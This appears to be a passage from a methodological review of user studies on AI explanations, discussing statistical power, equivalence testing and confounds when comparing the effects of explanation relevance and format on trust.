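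Suppose the equivalence margin is 0.2 standard deviations. With 71 people per format, the 90% interval extends about 0.28 on either side of the observed difference. Even if the two groups reported exactly the same average trust, the interval would run from about −0.28 to 0.28, which extends past the margin, so the test would not establish equivalence. Researchers would need about 430 people per format to have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when average trust is truly the same for both formats.

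In the egg experiment, final trust was 2.9 points higher with the bar chart than with rules. If the standard deviation was about 10.5 points, the 90% interval runs from roughly zero to six points in favour of the chart. The chart group already reported more trust before seeing any explanation, so the chart probably did not cause all of this difference. But these scores do not rule out a difference of three points, which could matter to a designer.

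Haag's estimate for the effect of adding an explanation on accuracy has a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.16. The interval excludes zero, so the average improvement in those experiments was statistically significant, but it was too small to matter in practice if differences below 0.2 are treated as negligible. The earlier estimate by Schemmer and colleagues could not support this conclusion, because its interval extended to 0.30.

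### Comparing sofas with good charts

Changing the relevance of an explanation has so far tended to affect trust more clearly than changing its format. But experiments on relevance usually compare sensible features with absurd ones, while most experiments on format compare a good chart with good prose.

Suppose a panel rates features for relevance and formats for quality, both from 0 to 10, and each extra point on either scale raises trust by 0.1 standard deviations. If a model labels a photo as a cat, the cat's ears might score 9 and a sofa 1, so an experiment comparing explanations that cite them should find a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. A good chart might score 8 and a good paragraph 7, so the difference between them should be 0.1. An experiment with 20 people per group would have about a 70% chance of detecting the effect of relevance, while one with 71 per group would have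 less than a 10% chance of detecting the effect of format. Researchers would probably conclude that relevance matters and format doesn't, even though trust is equally sensitive to both.

The cat-and-dog experiment used only boxes that raters had clearly judged relevant or irrelevant, to make the contrast in relevance large. This is a good way to test whether relevance has any effect, but it excludes the borderline features that real systems also produce, such as someone's means of transport in a prediction of obesity.

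Larger differences in format can have large effects too. In the QCancer studies, when the patient was low-risk, members of the public identified the most important feature far more often from the occlusion text than from the hard-to-read chart of the same scores.

A fairer experiment would use several levels of both relevance and format, from poor to excellent, and have the same panel rate them all. Researchers could then compare how much trust changes for each point on the panel's scale, though this assumes that a point of relevance is comparable to a point of format. Designers may find it more useful to sample both factors from existing products. If developers' charts vary from clear to unreadable while nearly all their models use sensible features, improving the charts could do more good even if users are more sensitive to relevance.

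A manipulation also has a weaker effect when participants pay less attention to it. Students had to rate every box in the cat-and-dog experiment, while many participants in the student-dropout experiment hardly read the explanations. Suppose a change of format raises trust by 0.4 standard deviations among people who read the explanation, but half of the participants ignore it. The average effect falls to 0.2, and the sample needed to detect it rises from about 100 people per group to 394.

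### Sessions, stakes, models and scales

Participants in these experiments typically judge 4 to 40 cases in one sitting. According to the Bayesian account, irrelevant features should matter most when people know little about a system's record, so short sessions may exaggerate their effect. People might also get used to an awkward chart after a few weeks. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have seldom studied how reliance develops over time.

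Low stakes could bias the results in the opposite direction. Raees and Papangelis report that people are less likely to over-rely on a system when a mistake could embarrass them, as in an email to their boss, than when they are judging the sentiment of a tweet. If higher stakes make people pay more attention, the two-route theory predicts that they will respond more to relevance and less to superficial features of the format. Experiments with small bonuses may therefore underestimate the effect of relevance on doctors or judges, but it is unclear whether this bias outweighs the effect of short sessions.

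Seven of the 22 reliance experiments used a simulated AI system, and simulation can remove a reason to look at the features. In the cat-and-dog experiment, the relevance of the boxes did not depend on whether the label was correct, so students could not learn to spot mistakes from strange boxes. With a real classifier, strange features might be more common when the answer is wrong, and users who noticed this could calibrate their reliance better.

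Measures of trust vary even more than the systems studied. One study used a long questionnaire about a tweet classifier, another asked for a single rating of a QCancer explanation, and a third asked a question about deploying a bail model.

A less reliable scale also makes the same effect look smaller. If random error accounts for 40% of the variation in people's scores, a true difference of 0.5 standard deviations shrinks to 0.5 × √0.6, or about 0.39. An experiment would need about 105 people per group to detect it, instead of 64. Researchers can correct for this if they know how reliable each scale is, but the correction doesn't make trust in a cancer chart comparable to trust in a bail model.
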